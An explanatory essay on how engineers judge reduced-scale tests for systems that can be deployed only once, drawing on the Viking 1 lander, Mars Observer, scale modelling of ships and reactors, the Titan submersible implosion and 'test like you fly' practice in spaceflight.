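# Accepting reduced-scale tests for systems that can be deployed only once

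## One-time irreversible systems and partial tests

Engineers usually test a machine at full size and under full load, then fix what breaks. Some systems can't be tested this way. A Mars spacecraft first undergoes the full conditions of its mission in flight, and no mechanic can reach it after launch. A gene drive, a genetic change that biologists design to spread through a wild population, gets its first real trial when the altered animals leave the laboratory, and nobody can call them back. Some researchers put very capable AI systems in the same group.

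A one-time irreversible system is one whose first real use nobody can fully rehearse and whose failure nobody can repair or undo. Its builders cannot run a full-scale test, which is a test of the complete system at its real size and load in the conditions of use. They have to rely on a reduced-scale test, which lacks at least one of these features, and decide, often with a regulator, whether it is good enough evidence to deploy the system.

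### One-time, irreversible and one-shot

A one-time deployment limits what people can learn beforehand, and an irreversible one limits what they can do afterwards. A system can be either without being the other. A bank that moves all its accounts to new computers over a weekend cannot rehearse Monday morning, when every customer logs in at once. The move happens only once, but the bank can switch back on Tuesday if it has kept the old computers running. Removing an appendix is irreversible, but surgeons have done it so often that they know the risks well.

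Whether a system can be deployed only once also depends on what one counts as the system. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which uses lost space probes to argue about AI, gives the example of a shoe company whose designers can try many shoes but whose founders get one launch. Conversely, losing a probe ends that mission for good, but NASA can send another probe.

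Airbags and missiles are better called one-shot devices than one-time systems. Use destroys them, but factories make them in batches, so engineers can fire a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Mars Observer, a NASA spacecraft that failed in 1993, carried several one-shot valves, each opened by a small explosive charge. Engineers had fired ten valves from the same lot before accepting it, and none threw out its charge. That result alone is weak evidence, because if one valve in four were bad, ten good firings in a row would still happen about 6 per cent of the time. But when investigators examined the fired valves after the loss, they found that each had lost about two of the four threads holding the charge in place. This damage showed how close the valves had come to failing, which a count of successes could not.

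NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) calls the spacecraft "one-of-a-kind". Engineers could sample its parts, such as the valves, or look at the record of somewhat similar spacecraft, but they had no second Mars Observer to test first.

### Viking 1: losing the means of repair

The Viking 1 lander touched down on Mars on 20 July 1976 for a planned 90-day mission and was still sending pictures and weather data six years later. It lasted partly because engineers could send it new software by radio. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) gives the account from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission for NASA.

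By 1982 the lander's radio link had few backups left. Controllers had shut down the orbiter in August 1980, when it ran out of the gas that kept it steady. One of the lander's two command receivers had failed, and the other worked only through the high-gain antenna, a dish that has to point at Earth. The lander could transmit only through that dish. A stored program, written to last until 1994, aimed the antenna.

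In January 1982, in case the last receiver failed, the engineers sent the lander a program that would start a transmission on its own if about two months passed without a command from Earth. The program would not help if the dish pointed the wrong way.

Three of the lander's four batteries had lost much of their capacity, and after a review in August 1982 the team decided to discharge the batteries to a set voltage instead of for a fixed time. A tracking station in Australia sent the new instructions on 19 November 1982. The lander did not reply, and the project declared an emergency the next day. The engineers first suspected that a low-voltage switch had tripped. They soon realised that the new battery instructions had overwritten the antenna's pointing parameters in the computer's memory, so the dish was presumably still turning on schedule but towards the wrong parts of the sky.

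They worked out where the dish might now be pointing and sent commands when some signal should get through, first by hand and then, from February 1983, with new software that could send 30 commands every 20 minutes. They tried to restart the computer, switch to the spare transmitter and drive the dish to its end stops to realign it. The lander did not respond, and the project gave up in March. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced one more attempt to listen, on 5 May, in case the lander began transmitting by itself, but the project never regained contact.

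The overwritten memory explains the silence, but no data came back after the update, so it has not been proved to be the whole cause. The engineers considered other faults too. There is firmer evidence for the date and for where the antenna pointed. Mudgway records 19 November and an antenna aimed at Earth. *Irretrievability* gives 11 November and has the antenna pointing at the orbiter, which had been off for two years by then.

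Until that November, engineers could repair faults in the lander's software, but only through one channel. A routine repair then accidentally damaged that channel. A change that can damage the means of repair is therefore irreversible, even if engineers were able to undo many earlier changes.

### Mars Observer: eleven months that nobody rehearsed

Mars Observer started as a cheap adaptation of a production-line satellite built for Earth orbit. It launched on 25 September 1992. On 21 August 1993, three days before it was to enter orbit around Mars, it began to pressurize its fuel tanks, and controllers never received another signal from it.

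There was no record of the failure because the transmitter was off. The explosive valves that start the pressurization jolt the spacecraft, and the project had never qualified the transmitter's amplifier tubes to withstand this. To protect the tubes, controllers had planned to keep the transmitter off for 14 minutes. NASA's investigation board called the decision not to qualify the tubes an error, and thought the cause would very likely be known if the telemetry had been on. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted the board's chairman, Timothy Coffey, as saying that conclusive evidence was impossible.

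The board worked by elimination through some 60 possible failures. It judged the most probable cause to be a leak of the oxidizer, nitrogen tetroxide, which supplies oxygen to the engine and ignites on contact with the fuel, monomethyl hydrazine. One helium supply pressurized both tanks, and check valves, which let fluid through one way only, were meant to stop the oxidizer from flowing back up the shared pipes. Over eleven months, some of it probably leaked through and condensed in the cold tubing. When the explosive valves opened, the helium would have swept it into the fuel line, where the reaction could burst the pipe and leave the spacecraft spinning.

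The original plan was to pressurize the tanks five days after launch. The project moved this to 68 hours before the engine was due to fire, because propellant leaking past the valves after pressurization could form salts that foul the pressure regulators, as had happened on Viking. But the change meant that the check valves had to hold back the oxidizer for eleven months in the cold before the system was used. The builders had accepted those valves "through qualification by similarity", based on their use in satellites in Earth orbit, where the pipes are warm and regularly flushed.

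After the loss, JPL bench-tested identical valves. Extrapolated to eleven months, the leakage came to one or two grams of oxidizer even if no valve was faulty. The board calculated that a few tenths of a gram in the fuel line would be cause for serious concern. It is less certain that the mixture would burst the pipe. The Air Force's Phillips Laboratory ran twelve mixing tests. Ten produced no significant pressure, one gave a reading that may have been an instrument fault, and one bulged a steel tube, which implied a pressure of 11,000 to 12,000 pounds per square inch. Samples of the spacecraft's thinner titanium tubing had burst at between 10,500 and 12,500. The board described its conclusion as "supported (but not proven)" and left three other causes open: a failed pressure regulator, a charge shot out of an explosive valve, and a short circuit in the power supply. JPL's *Potential Causes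 of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* reports that the laboratory's own board also included the leaking oxidizer among its scenarios.

*Irretrievability* says the explosion came when the engine restarted, but in the board's reconstruction it came earlier, during pressurization, and the engine never restarted. The essay's larger point, that tests on Earth could not have reproduced the flight, is true of the flight as a whole, because no chamber offers eleven months of cold, vacuum and weightlessness. It is less true of the leak, which JPL found on the ground within months, using ordinary valves and a test that ran for a few hundred hours at most. Before launch, the project had no reduced-scale test aimed at this kind of failure.

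### Ways of reducing a test

A test can fall short of full scale in six respects.

| What the test reduces | Example |
|---|---|
| Size | An aircraft designer puts a small model in a wind tunnel. |
| Load | An engineer drives one lorry across a bridge that will carry forty. |
| Duration | Mars Observer's test programme gave the assembled spacecraft 300 hours of thermal-vacuum testing; the flight lasted about 7,900 hours. |
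| Number of uses | A company tries a drug on 3,000 people, and doctors then prescribe it to millions. |
| Completeness | Manufacturers certified the parts of Mars Observer's pressurization system as clean, but the board found no record of anyone checking the assembled system. |
| Realism | The Phillips Laboratory mixed the propellants under Earth's gravity, which the board thought probably made a significant difference. |

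Most real tests reduce several of these together. The mixing tests were also limited in number, with twelve runs, and in completeness, with a steel-pipe rig in place of a spacecraft. How much a reduction matters depends on the fault. Three hundred hours in a vacuum chamber is plenty for finding a circuit that overheats on its first day, but for a slow leak it covers about 4 per cent of the exposure, and the engineers must extrapolate the rest.

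### The argument for going ahead

When people accept a reduced-scale test in place of a full one, they are relying on an argument, whether or not they write it down. Set out in full it has five premises:

1. Need: the full-scale test is impossible, would itself cause the harm, or costs more than it is worth.
2. Similarity: the reduced test brings out the same failure mechanisms as real use, and a known rule links its results to real use.
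3. Margin: the distance between the predicted performance and the level at which the system fails is large compared with the uncertainty in both.
4. Contained residual risk: the risk left after the tests and analysis, including the chance that the analysis is wrong, is small and limited enough to accept.
5. Authority: the person or body entitled to accept that risk has done so, on a written record.

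Therefore, deploy without the full-scale test.

These five conditions organize the subject, but no regulator uses them as a standard. The argument for accepting a reduced-scale test needs all five. People cite need first, but the impossibility of a full test does not make the system any less likely to fail. The evidence of safety comes from similarity and margin. Residual risk accounts for the possibility that this evidence is misleading, and authority determines who answers for the decision.

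Mars Observer met the first condition, since the full mission could not be tested before launch. It failed on similarity, because tests on warm, regularly flushed pipes do not reveal a leak that builds up in cold ones. It had no margin, because the leakage that JPL later predicted was several times the amount that worried the board. The residual risk was contained in one respect, as the spacecraft carried no crew and its loss hurt nobody.

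Authority usually takes one of three legal forms, and the laws behind them vary by industry. A waiver is a recorded decision by an entitled authority to proceed without a normally required test. An exemption takes a person, product or class of cases outside a rule. Equivalent compliance means the applicant meets a rule's purpose another way, and the authority accepts this as meeting the rule itself.

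Both missions had waivers. Viking's was for an equipment rule that NASA must be able to switch a spacecraft's transmitter on and off from Earth. The self-starting program might leave the lander transmitting with nobody able to stop it. The engineers replied that they would program the transmitter to shut down in 1996, and that if this failed, the lander's generator would by then be too weak to power it. The waiver was granted on 20 January 1982, a week before the program was sent to the lander. Mars Observer's waiver was for a test. The project's specification set how many times engineers should fire each explosive device on the ground, and JPL approved the builder's request to change the plan.

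A waiver covers only known risks. The project had identified three places in the spacecraft's command and data system where one fault could disable the whole system, and had formally accepted the risk of each. The board agreed with those decisions, but nobody identified a fourth such place until the investigation.

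## Scale models and when they predict the full system

Similarity, the second of the five conditions, requires a known rule for predicting results in real use from test results. When the test uses a smaller copy of the full system, the rule usually comes from dimensional analysis, which uses the units of physical quantities to work out how a result depends on size. Dimensional analysis also shows when a copy cannot match the original in every way that matters.

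### Dimensional analysis and a ship model

Edgar Buckingham, an American physicist, gave the method its standard form in 1914. His pi theorem concerns any phenomenon that n quantities determine, where the units of those quantities draw on k independent dimensions such as mass, length and time. The full relation between the quantities,

f(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ) = 0,

then reduces to a shorter one between n − k pure numbers, each of which combines some of the original quantities so that their units cancel:

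F(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ₋ₖ) = 0.

If a model and the real system match on all but one of the dimensionless numbers that describe their behavior, they must also match on the remaining one, whatever their sizes. An engineer can therefore measure that number on the model and convert it into a force or a pressure at full size.

Take a ship moving at a steady speed through calm water. Six quantities matter: its resistance R, length L and speed V, the water's density ρ and viscosity μ, and gravity g. Their units draw on three dimensions, so three pure numbers remain:

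- the resistance coefficient, C = R / (½ρV²S), where S is the hull's wetted area, which grows as L²;
- the Froude number, Fr = V / √(gL), which governs the waves the hull makes;
- the Reynolds number, Re = ρVL / μ, which governs the friction of the water along the hull.

The coefficient C depends only on the Froude number and the Reynolds number, so a scale model that matched both would have the same C as the ship. Suppose a ship is 150 metres long and sails at 10 metres per second, and a 1/25-scale model is 6 metres long. To match the Froude number, speed must scale with the square root of length, so the model must move at one fifth of the ship's speed, or 2 metres per second. But the Reynolds number is proportional to speed times length, so the model's Reynolds number is 125 times too small, about 10 million against the ship's 1.25 billion. Matching it in water would require towing the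 model at 250 metres per second, and the Froude numbers would then no longer match. A liquid 125 times less viscous than water for its density would allow both to match, but there isn't one.

In the 1870s, the English engineer William Froude developed a way to predict a ship's resistance from a towed model. He treated resistance as the sum of a wave part and a friction part, and estimated friction by towing flat planks. Modern towing tanks use a similar method with a standard friction formula from 1957, C = 0.075 / (log₁₀Re − 2)², which gives, for example, a friction coefficient of 0.0030 for the model and about 0.0015 for the ship. If the tank measures a total of 0.0045 on the model, the wave part is 0.0015. Engineers use the same wave part for the ship and add the ship's calculated friction, for a total of 0.0030. Applying the model's 0.0045 directly to the ship would overestimate its resistance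 by half.

So engineers measure one force in the tank and calculate the other. Water can flow smoothly along the front of a small model where it would be turbulent on a ship, which changes the friction, so testers fix studs or strips of sand near the bow to make the flow turbulent. Shipbuilders trust the procedure because they have compared its predictions with the sea trials of a great many ships, but no such record exists for a system that can be deployed only once.

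### A quarter-height copy of a reactor

A ship's resistance depends on two dimensionless numbers, but the behavior of a nuclear reactor losing its cooling water depends on dozens, because water boils, drains, condenses and flows back all at once. No small-scale model can match them all. Around 1990, Novak Zuber of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed hierarchical two-tiered scaling, a method for deciding which numbers to match.

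The analyst first divides the plant into systems, then into components, then into the water, steam and metal inside each component, and collects the volumes, areas and flow rates. In the top-down analysis, the analyst uses the balances of mass, momentum and energy for a whole component to calculate a number Π = ωτ for each process, where ω is the fraction of the component's contents that the process changes each second and τ is the time that fluid spends there. A process with a tiny Π changes little in that time, so the analyst can drop it. Finally, in the bottom-up analysis, the analyst studies the most important local processes in detail, such as how steam and water divide where two pipes meet. The mismatch that remains in each process is its distortion, D = (Π of the plant − Π of the model) / Π of the plant.

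Oregon State University used this method to design the Advanced Plant Experiment, or APEX, a test facility for Westinghouse's AP600 reactor. The AP600's emergency cooling relies on gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas instead of pumps. These forces are weak, so Westinghouse needed evidence that they would keep water over the core for hours and days after a pipe broke. APEX used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Its main ratios to the plant were as follows.

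| Quantity | APEX to AP600 |
|---|---|
| Height | 1:4 |
| Flow area | 1:48 |
| Volume | 1:192 |
| Fluid speed | 1:2 |
| Time | 1:2 |
| Power | 1:96 |

The designers chose a height of 1/4 and an area of 1/48 of full scale, and the other ratios follow from these. Water that falls or circulates under gravity moves at a speed proportional to the square root of the height, as in Froude scaling, so at a quarter of the height it moves at half the speed and covers a quarter of the distance in half the time. The volume is 1/4 times 1/48, or 1/192, and the flow rate is 1/48 times 1/2, or 1/96.

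With these ratios, a tank that holds 1/192 of the water and drains at 1/96 of the rate empties in half the time. Heaters with 1/96 of the power also boil away 1/192 of the water in half the time. Whether the core stays covered depends on the balance between boiling and refilling, so the outcome in APEX is the same as in the plant but happens twice as fast. The operators also had to make the heater power fall twice as fast as the heat from real spent fuel.

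APEX differed from the plant in other ways. It could run at only about 400 pounds per square inch (psi), compared with 2,250 in the plant, so it could not reproduce the first minutes of an accident. Its vessels and pipes were about a seventh as wide as the plant's (the square root of 48 is 6.9), which gave each litre of water about seven times as much wall to exchange heat with. Engineers calculated the distortion for each phase of an accident; by a common rule of thumb, a Π between half and twice the plant's is acceptable. For the high-pressure phase, they used two full-height, full-pressure facilities, SPES-2 in Italy, at 1/395 of the plant's volume, and ROSA in Japan, at about 1/30.

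Engineers used the experiments to check computer programs, rather than scaling APEX's results directly up to full size. The programs had to reproduce the results from all three facilities before engineers relied on them for the plant. Matching all three is stronger evidence than matching one, because the facilities had different distortions, and a program that matched one by luck would probably have been wrong about another. The evidence is weaker for anything that depends on width, because all three were much narrower than the reactor.

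### When a small specimen is too strong

Dimensional analysis also predicts that beams of the same shape and material will break at the same stress whatever their size, provided that stress depends only on the material's strength and the beam's dimensions. This works well for ductile steel but fails for materials that break by cracking. In those materials, the energy needed to extend a crack, together with the stiffness and strength, defines a length that does not shrink with the model if the model is made of the same material.

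Zdeněk Bažant, an engineer at Northwestern University, published a law for this in 1984. It covers quasi-brittle materials such as concrete, rock, sea ice and many fibre composites, in which a zone of tiny cracks forms before a large crack runs:

σ = Bf / √(1 + D/D₀)

Here σ is the load at failure divided by the cross-section, f is the strength of the material, and D is the size of the structure. B and D₀ are constants that engineers find by experiment for each material and shape. The law comes from comparing the elastic energy released by cracking with the energy needed to make the crack grow. When similar structures crack in similar ways, the energy released grows with the square of the size, but the energy needed grows only in proportion to the crack's length. A large structure therefore releases more energy for each millimetre of crack, and fails at a lower stress.

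Suppose the full-size part has D = 3D₀ and engineers break a third-scale specimen, with D = D₀. The part fails at Bf/√4, or 0.50Bf, and the specimen at Bf/√2, or 0.71Bf, so the specimen overstates the part's strength by 41 per cent. If the engineers set the working load from the specimen's strength with a safety factor of 1.25, the part would fail at 88 per cent of that load. The error disappears for very small structures and approaches 73 per cent (a factor of √3) for very large ones. Engineers cannot tell from tests at one size where in this range a design lies, so they have to break specimens of several sizes to find D₀.

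Chance adds to the effect, because a larger piece of material is more likely to contain a bad flaw. In the statistical theory of the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull, strength falls with volume V as V^(−1/m), where m is large for materials of consistent strength. A third-scale specimen has 1/27 of the volume, so with m = 20 it would be about 18 per cent stronger on average than the full-size part. Because of both effects, a small specimen can pass a test that the full-size part would fail, and if the small specimen fails, the full-size part probably would too. The exception is a model that has worse flaws than the full-size part because it was harder to make.

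### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, wanted to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Its submersible, Titan, had a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. Carbon fibre is light, and a cylinder has more usable room than the metal spheres used in most deep-diving submersibles. However, investigators know of no other crewed submersible with a carbon-fibre hull that has dived as deep. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded at about 3,350 metres, killing all five people on board.

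Three government investigations followed. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation reported in August 2025, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) that October. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada completed *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* in June 2026.

OceanGate tested one-third-scale models of Titan's hull, which in principle could reveal a good deal. The average stress around the wall of a cylinder under outside pressure p is pR/t, where R is the outer radius and t the wall thickness. Titan's hull had a five-inch wall and an outer radius of about 33 inches. OceanGate's 2020 model had a 1.5-inch wall and an outer radius of about 10 inches. At the pressure around the Titanic wreck, about 5,550 psi, the average stress is about 37,000 psi in both.

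A hull can also buckle, which means that it suddenly loses its shape. The pressure at which a perfect elastic shell buckles is likewise independent of scale. *A Machine Learning Enabled MDO for Bio-Inspired Autonomous Underwater Gliders* (2026), a study of how to design small unmanned craft, uses this approximation for an ellipsoidal hull:

P = 2E / √(3(1 − ν²)) × (t/R)²

E is the material's stiffness, ν is a number without units that measures how much the material bulges sideways when squeezed, and R is the smallest radius of curvature. The formula for a cylinder is different and also includes its length, but there too lengths appear only as ratios. A model that shrinks every length by the same factor should therefore buckle at the same pressure as the real hull.

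Flaws do not follow this rule. Carbon-fibre tape has the same thickness in a model as in a hull, so the 2020 model had 202 layers of tape and the hull had 665. A void of a given size weakens a thin wall more, but a thick wall has more places for voids to form. Boeing warned OceanGate in a 2013 feasibility study that defects become more likely as the wall gets thicker. It also thought the glued joints between the cylinder and its metal ends were uncertain enough to need more research. The joints on the first models had stainless-steel rings, but Titan's had titanium ones. Crushing a model once, at any scale, does not show how many dives a hull will survive.

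### Four models of the first hull

In June 2015 OceanGate's contractor, Spencer Composites, calculated that the design had a safety factor of about 2.2 at 6,000 metres, meaning that crushing the hull would take 2.2 times the pressure at that depth. The NTSB gives the predicted implosion depth as 13,200 metres. Spencer wrote that scale tests had to confirm the material strength it had assumed. A laboratory at the University of Washington then ran four tests to see whether the design could withstand the pressure at 6,000 metres, about 8,800 psi.

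| Date | Ends of the model | Failure pressure (psi) | Share of the pressure at 6,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2015 | Carbon-fibre domes | 4,285 | 49% |
| February 2016 | Aluminium plates | 6,000 | 68% |
| 11 March 2016 | Carbon-fibre domes | 4,009 | 46% |
| 7 July 2016 | Aluminium plates | 6,502 | 74% |

A dome failed in both the December and March tests, which is weak evidence about the cylinder. OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, told stakeholders after the December test that the cylinder was undamaged. The company later switched from carbon-fibre to titanium domes, which was a sound use of the model.

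The other two results are harder to dismiss. A university engineer told the Marine Board of Investigation that he believed the ends had failed in February. According to the NTSB, however, Rush said that a model that imploded at the same depth, 4,200 metres, had a delamination (a separation between layers) in its cylinder. The American account gives the July model's depth as 4,304 metres, and the Canadian account gives 4,465. The pressure in the July test is a more reliable figure than either depth, and it was about 16 per cent higher than at the wreck.

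OceanGate's contract for the full-size hull specified a working pressure of 6,600 psi and a safety factor of 2.25, so the hull should have survived 14,850 psi. The best model failed at 44 per cent of that, which is below the working pressure.

OceanGate's director of engineering urged Spencer to change the models and keep testing. Spencer declined, confident that its design would hold. The director then proposed to Rush another third-scale model, this time with titanium domes, for $100,000 to $150,000, and OceanGate refused. When the Marine Board of Investigation asked the university's engineer about building a full-size hull without a successful model, the engineer said it would be prudent to keep testing models until one succeeded.

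OceanGate built the hull in 2017. It reached 4,000 metres without a crew and 3,939 metres with people on board. An employee found a crack in the cylinder in 2019, after 13 dives deeper than 100 metres, some with cracking sounds. Pressure tests that October opened more cracks, and the company scrapped the hull.

### The second hull

For the replacement, a new contractor predicted an implosion depth of about 7,500 metres and a buckling pressure 5.6 times the pressure at 3,800 metres. Both figures assumed a perfectly made cylinder. The contractor recommended testing the actual material, but the Canadian investigators found no sign that anyone had done so.

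In 2020 OceanGate had two new third-scale models made from tape already soaked in resin, each cured in one step. Both developed large wrinkles. The accounts of the tests again differ. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reports that the models failed at 3,000 and 3,300 metres. The NTSB reports that one imploded at 2,800 metres and that OceanGate stopped the other test at 2,500 because sensors showed that the model was about to fail. On either account, neither model would have withstood the pressure at the depth of the Titanic.

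OceanGate and its contractor blamed the wrinkles, and the Canadian board agreed that the models were a poor guide to the hull because their small diameter had made the wrinkles worse. This reversed the usual size effect, since the small models were weaker than a large one might have been. OceanGate then changed the manufacturing method. Electroimpact, which wound the tape, insisted on building the wall as five one-inch layers and curing each before adding the next. This reduced the wrinkles but did not remove them, and OceanGate's staff ground the raised ones flat, cutting through fibres.

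The new method also put four glued joints inside the wall, which none of the models had. OceanGate considered building a third-scale model with the new method but decided against it to save money. After the accident, the NTSB examined scrap trimmed from the ends of the cylinder and found long voids in the glue between the first and second layers and between the third and fourth. In the wreckage, the wall had separated at the same two joints.

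Separation between layers matters because resistance to buckling grows with the square of the thickness. As a rough estimate, a one-inch layer that has come completely loose from a five-inch wall has about 1/25 of the whole wall's resistance. In Titan the layers may have separated only in places, and deep water pressed them together again, so the real loss was smaller. But the large calculated margin against buckling applied only to an intact wall. The NTSB concluded that part of the hull had probably buckled after layers separated. The Marine Board of Investigation left open whether the carbon fibre or the glue at one of the titanium rings failed first.

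OceanGate tested the second hull at full size. In February and March 2021 the hull passed four days of tests in a pressure tank, including one spell at a pressure equivalent to a depth of 4,200 metres, about 9 per cent above the pressure at the Titanic wreck. It then made 13 successful dives to the wreck in 2021 and 2022 and imploded on the way to the next one. The tank tests matched real use in size and pressure but not in the number of dives, and OceanGate's original goal had been a hull that could make 10,000.

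The Canadian investigators cut 18 samples from a trimmed end of the hull. The material's safety factor was 3.05 along the cylinder but only 1.11 around its circumference, where the wrinkles were, which was below the 1.25 that OceanGate had adopted. They also estimated how much of the hull's life its 24 deep dives and tank tests had used. The estimate was less than 0.00001 per cent for a flawless cylinder and more than 82 per cent for one as weak as the weakest sample that the NTSB had tested. A hull as strong as the NTSB's best sample would probably have survived. These estimates assume that the trimmed ends were typical of the whole hull.

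On that evidence the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) judged it likely that damage had built up with each dive. The NTSB places the first damage at the end of a dive in July 2022, when people heard a loud bang and the strain readings then changed, and thinks that more damage of unknown origin followed. The TSB couldn't determine whether the bang caused the change. *Findings from TSB investigation M23A0169* lists as the first cause that nobody had checked the finished cylinder against the design values, so OceanGate didn't know how long the cylinder would last.

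### Overrating a scaled test and ignoring a failed one

One of OceanGate's two errors with its tests was to ignore failures. When the models of the first hull fell far short of their target, the company trusted the calculation that the models were supposed to check. When the models of the second hull also failed, the contractor adjusted its calculation to match the failure pressure and offered to look further into the differences, but OceanGate declined.

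OceanGate had a fair reason to discount the 2020 models, since their wrinkles were worse than the full-size hull's would be. But a poor copy can't provide evidence for the hull either, so once OceanGate had set the results aside and changed the manufacturing method, it had no scaled evidence about the hull it was going to build. When a model fails, the builders should repair it and test again, or have a tested explanation of why the real system won't fail in the same way. If the system carries people, the doubt should count against diving until they have done one of these.

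OceanGate's other error was to read too much into its tests. It fitted the hull with microphones to detect breaking fibres, and set the alarm levels partly from the scale models and the first hull. None of these had glued layers, so they could not show what noise a layered wall would make before it failed. The company also treated the tank tests as clearance for repeated dives, but surviving a few trips to slightly more than working pressure shows only that a hull was strong enough at the time.

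More careful people can make this second error too, because it does not require anyone to disregard a bad result. The way to avoid it is to ask which failure mechanisms the test could have triggered. The Titan's builders could have made a third-scale model with glued layers like the real hull's, put it through hundreds of pressure cycles in a tank, and then tested it to destruction. That would have tested the joints and the wear from repeated dives, but not the flaws peculiar to a five-inch wall. Finding those flaws takes full-size tests, and the Canadian board describes normal practice as hundreds or possibly thousands of cycles on full-size hulls, in a tank or at sea with nobody on board. The builders could have tested the Titan's hull this way before anyone dived in it, which is not possible for a Mars mission.

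## Testing components or milder conditions instead of the whole system

OceanGate's tank tests put Titan's actual hull under more than its working pressure, but they did not reproduce the wear from repeated dives. Spacecraft builders have a similar problem with nearly every test, because no chamber on Earth reproduces a whole mission. They test the parts separately, or the whole craft in milder conditions, and then must judge which faults these tests could miss.

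### Test like you fly

Space engineers call their answer "test like you fly". Nobody can follow the slogan literally, so it has become a procedure for dealing with the ways in which a test is unlike a flight. White and Tilney (2016), in *Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems*, set it out for the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government on space systems. Engineers write out the mission as a timeline, ask what could end it at each event, and design tests to look for those faults. For each test they then take four steps:

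1. They list the ways in which the test differs from the mission. White and Tilney call these differences exceptions.
2. They work out which faults each exception could hide, including faults that appear only when several conditions coincide.
3. They look for other evidence that the fault is absent, such as a different test or an analysis.
4. If they can't rule the fault out, they pass it as a risk to the person entitled to accept it.

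A thermal-vacuum test, in which engineers heat and cool a spacecraft in an airless chamber, differs from flight in many ways. The craft goes through four to eight cycles of heating and cooling, compared with hundreds or thousands in orbit. Pumps may take eight hours to remove the air, while a rocket leaves the atmosphere in minutes. Parts that unfold in space stay folded, because the chamber is too small or because gravity would strain them. Engineers usually check the subsystems one at a time, although in orbit they all run together. Most of these differences do no harm. But a test with the panels folded could miss a hinge that sticks in the cold, so engineers need other evidence that the hinge works, perhaps from chilling it on its own and moving it.

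White and Tilney use the Wide-Field Infrared Explorer (WIRE), a small NASA telescope cooled by solid hydrogen, to show the harm that missing an exception can do. WIRE launched on 4 March 1999. Soon after it reached orbit, the unit that controlled its explosive devices switched on and immediately released the telescope's cover. The hydrogen rushed out and the spacecraft tumbled, ending the mission. A chip in the unit gave uncontrolled outputs for a few milliseconds whenever it was turned on after several hours off. On WIRE, it armed and fired the charges within 14 milliseconds.

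The ground tests did not reveal this for several reasons. Engineers switched the unit on and off many times but never left it off long enough for the problem to appear, whereas by launch it had been off for weeks. When they tested the unit alone, the power supply's voltage rose too slowly to close the arming relays while the chip was misbehaving. In tests of the whole spacecraft, the device that stood in for the explosive charges had a 23-millisecond delay, which engineers had added to protect the relay contacts, and the false signal ended before the device could record it.

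If the engineers had had a list of exceptions, they might have asked what could happen in those 23 milliseconds, but they would still have had to think of a chip that misbehaves at power-on. The procedure depends on somebody imagining the fault, or at least the kind of fault, that a difference could hide.

### What engineers find when they test the whole system

A test of the whole system can reveal faults that nobody imagined. White and Tilney report on 50 tests, some lasting weeks, in which ground controllers operated a complete spacecraft before launch as they would in flight. The tests covered 23 spacecraft and found on average between three and four faults each that would have cut short the main mission. The spacecraft had already passed checks against their written requirements. In another case, a 72-hour rehearsal for the US Air Force broke down in the 68th hour because of software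 defects that every earlier test had missed.

Gill, Gurecki and colleagues add cases from human spaceflight in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*. Before the first Space Shuttle flight, NASA fired single main engines 575 times. It also ran 18 tests with three engines mounted together in a Shuttle tail section and fed from a flight-like tank, and these tests exposed at least four serious failures. Later, engineers preparing the American laboratory for the International Space Station put the real module through a typical day's work, and its main computers crashed. The software had passed its tests in a facility that did not accurately simulate the station's data traffic. The engineers reworked the software before launch.

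Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It tested the software for the journey in pieces instead of running the roughly 48 hours from launch to docking in a single test. On its first flight, in 2019, the capsule carried no crew and failed to reach the station.

Gill and colleagues work on Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, in which spacecraft from different builders will meet for the first time in space. They propose grading every test of a connection between two craft, from an A for flight hardware on both sides to a D for two off-the-shelf simulators. Engineers then record each gap between test and flight, decide whether it could endanger the crew or the mission, report it to the programme's managers and enter it in a single database. They have to judge the danger separately because the grade measures only how closely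 the test copies the flight. A D for a connection that carries temperature readings may matter less than a B for one that carries the command to fire an engine.

### Accepting the gaps that remain

Approving an exception records that managers know about the gap and accept it, but Gill and colleagues warn that approval does not reduce the risk. NASA has no agency-wide standard for these decisions, and its programmes often accept gaps near the end, when they have little time or money left to close them. Gill and colleagues want engineers to start listing exceptions while they are still planning the tests.

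Analysis can replace a test, but it is weaker evidence because it includes only the factors known at the time. The Aerospace Corporation's *Design Assurance*, a checklist for space programmes, therefore requires managers to keep treating a mission-ending fault as a risk if only analysis has ruled it out. Mars Observer's builders accepted their check valves because the valves had been used in Earth orbit, and did not keep treating them as a risk.

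White and Tilney go further and reject estimates of how likely a critical fault is. They argue that a flaw either exists or does not, so if a programme insists on a probability, it should use 50 per cent. This is poor probability theory, because not knowing whether a flaw exists doesn't make the odds even. If a spacecraft had ten independent suspected flaws at 50 per cent each, the chance of at least one being real would be 99.9 per cent, and no one would launch. But the rule has a practical purpose, because engineers had rated past fatal flaws as unlikely, and a low guess can lead a programme to drop a fault from its list before anyone has looked for it.

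Sometimes the only adequate test takes too long. The space station's solar panels turn on large bearings that had to last for decades in orbit. NASA lacked the time and money for a 30-year test and had no generally accepted way to speed one up. In late 2007 the bearings became so hard to turn that controllers had to stop them. Astronauts were able to reach the bearings, replace the worn parts and apply grease, so the gap in testing turned out to be tolerable.

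### Mars parachutes after Viking

A parachute on Mars has to open in about half a second, at well above the speed of sound, and no one can repair it. In the 1960s and 1970s, NASA used rockets and balloons to test the Viking landers' parachutes at supersonic speed high above the Earth, where the air is about as thin as on Mars. These tests led to the disk-gap-band parachute, which has a disk of fabric, an open gap around it, and a band of fabric below.

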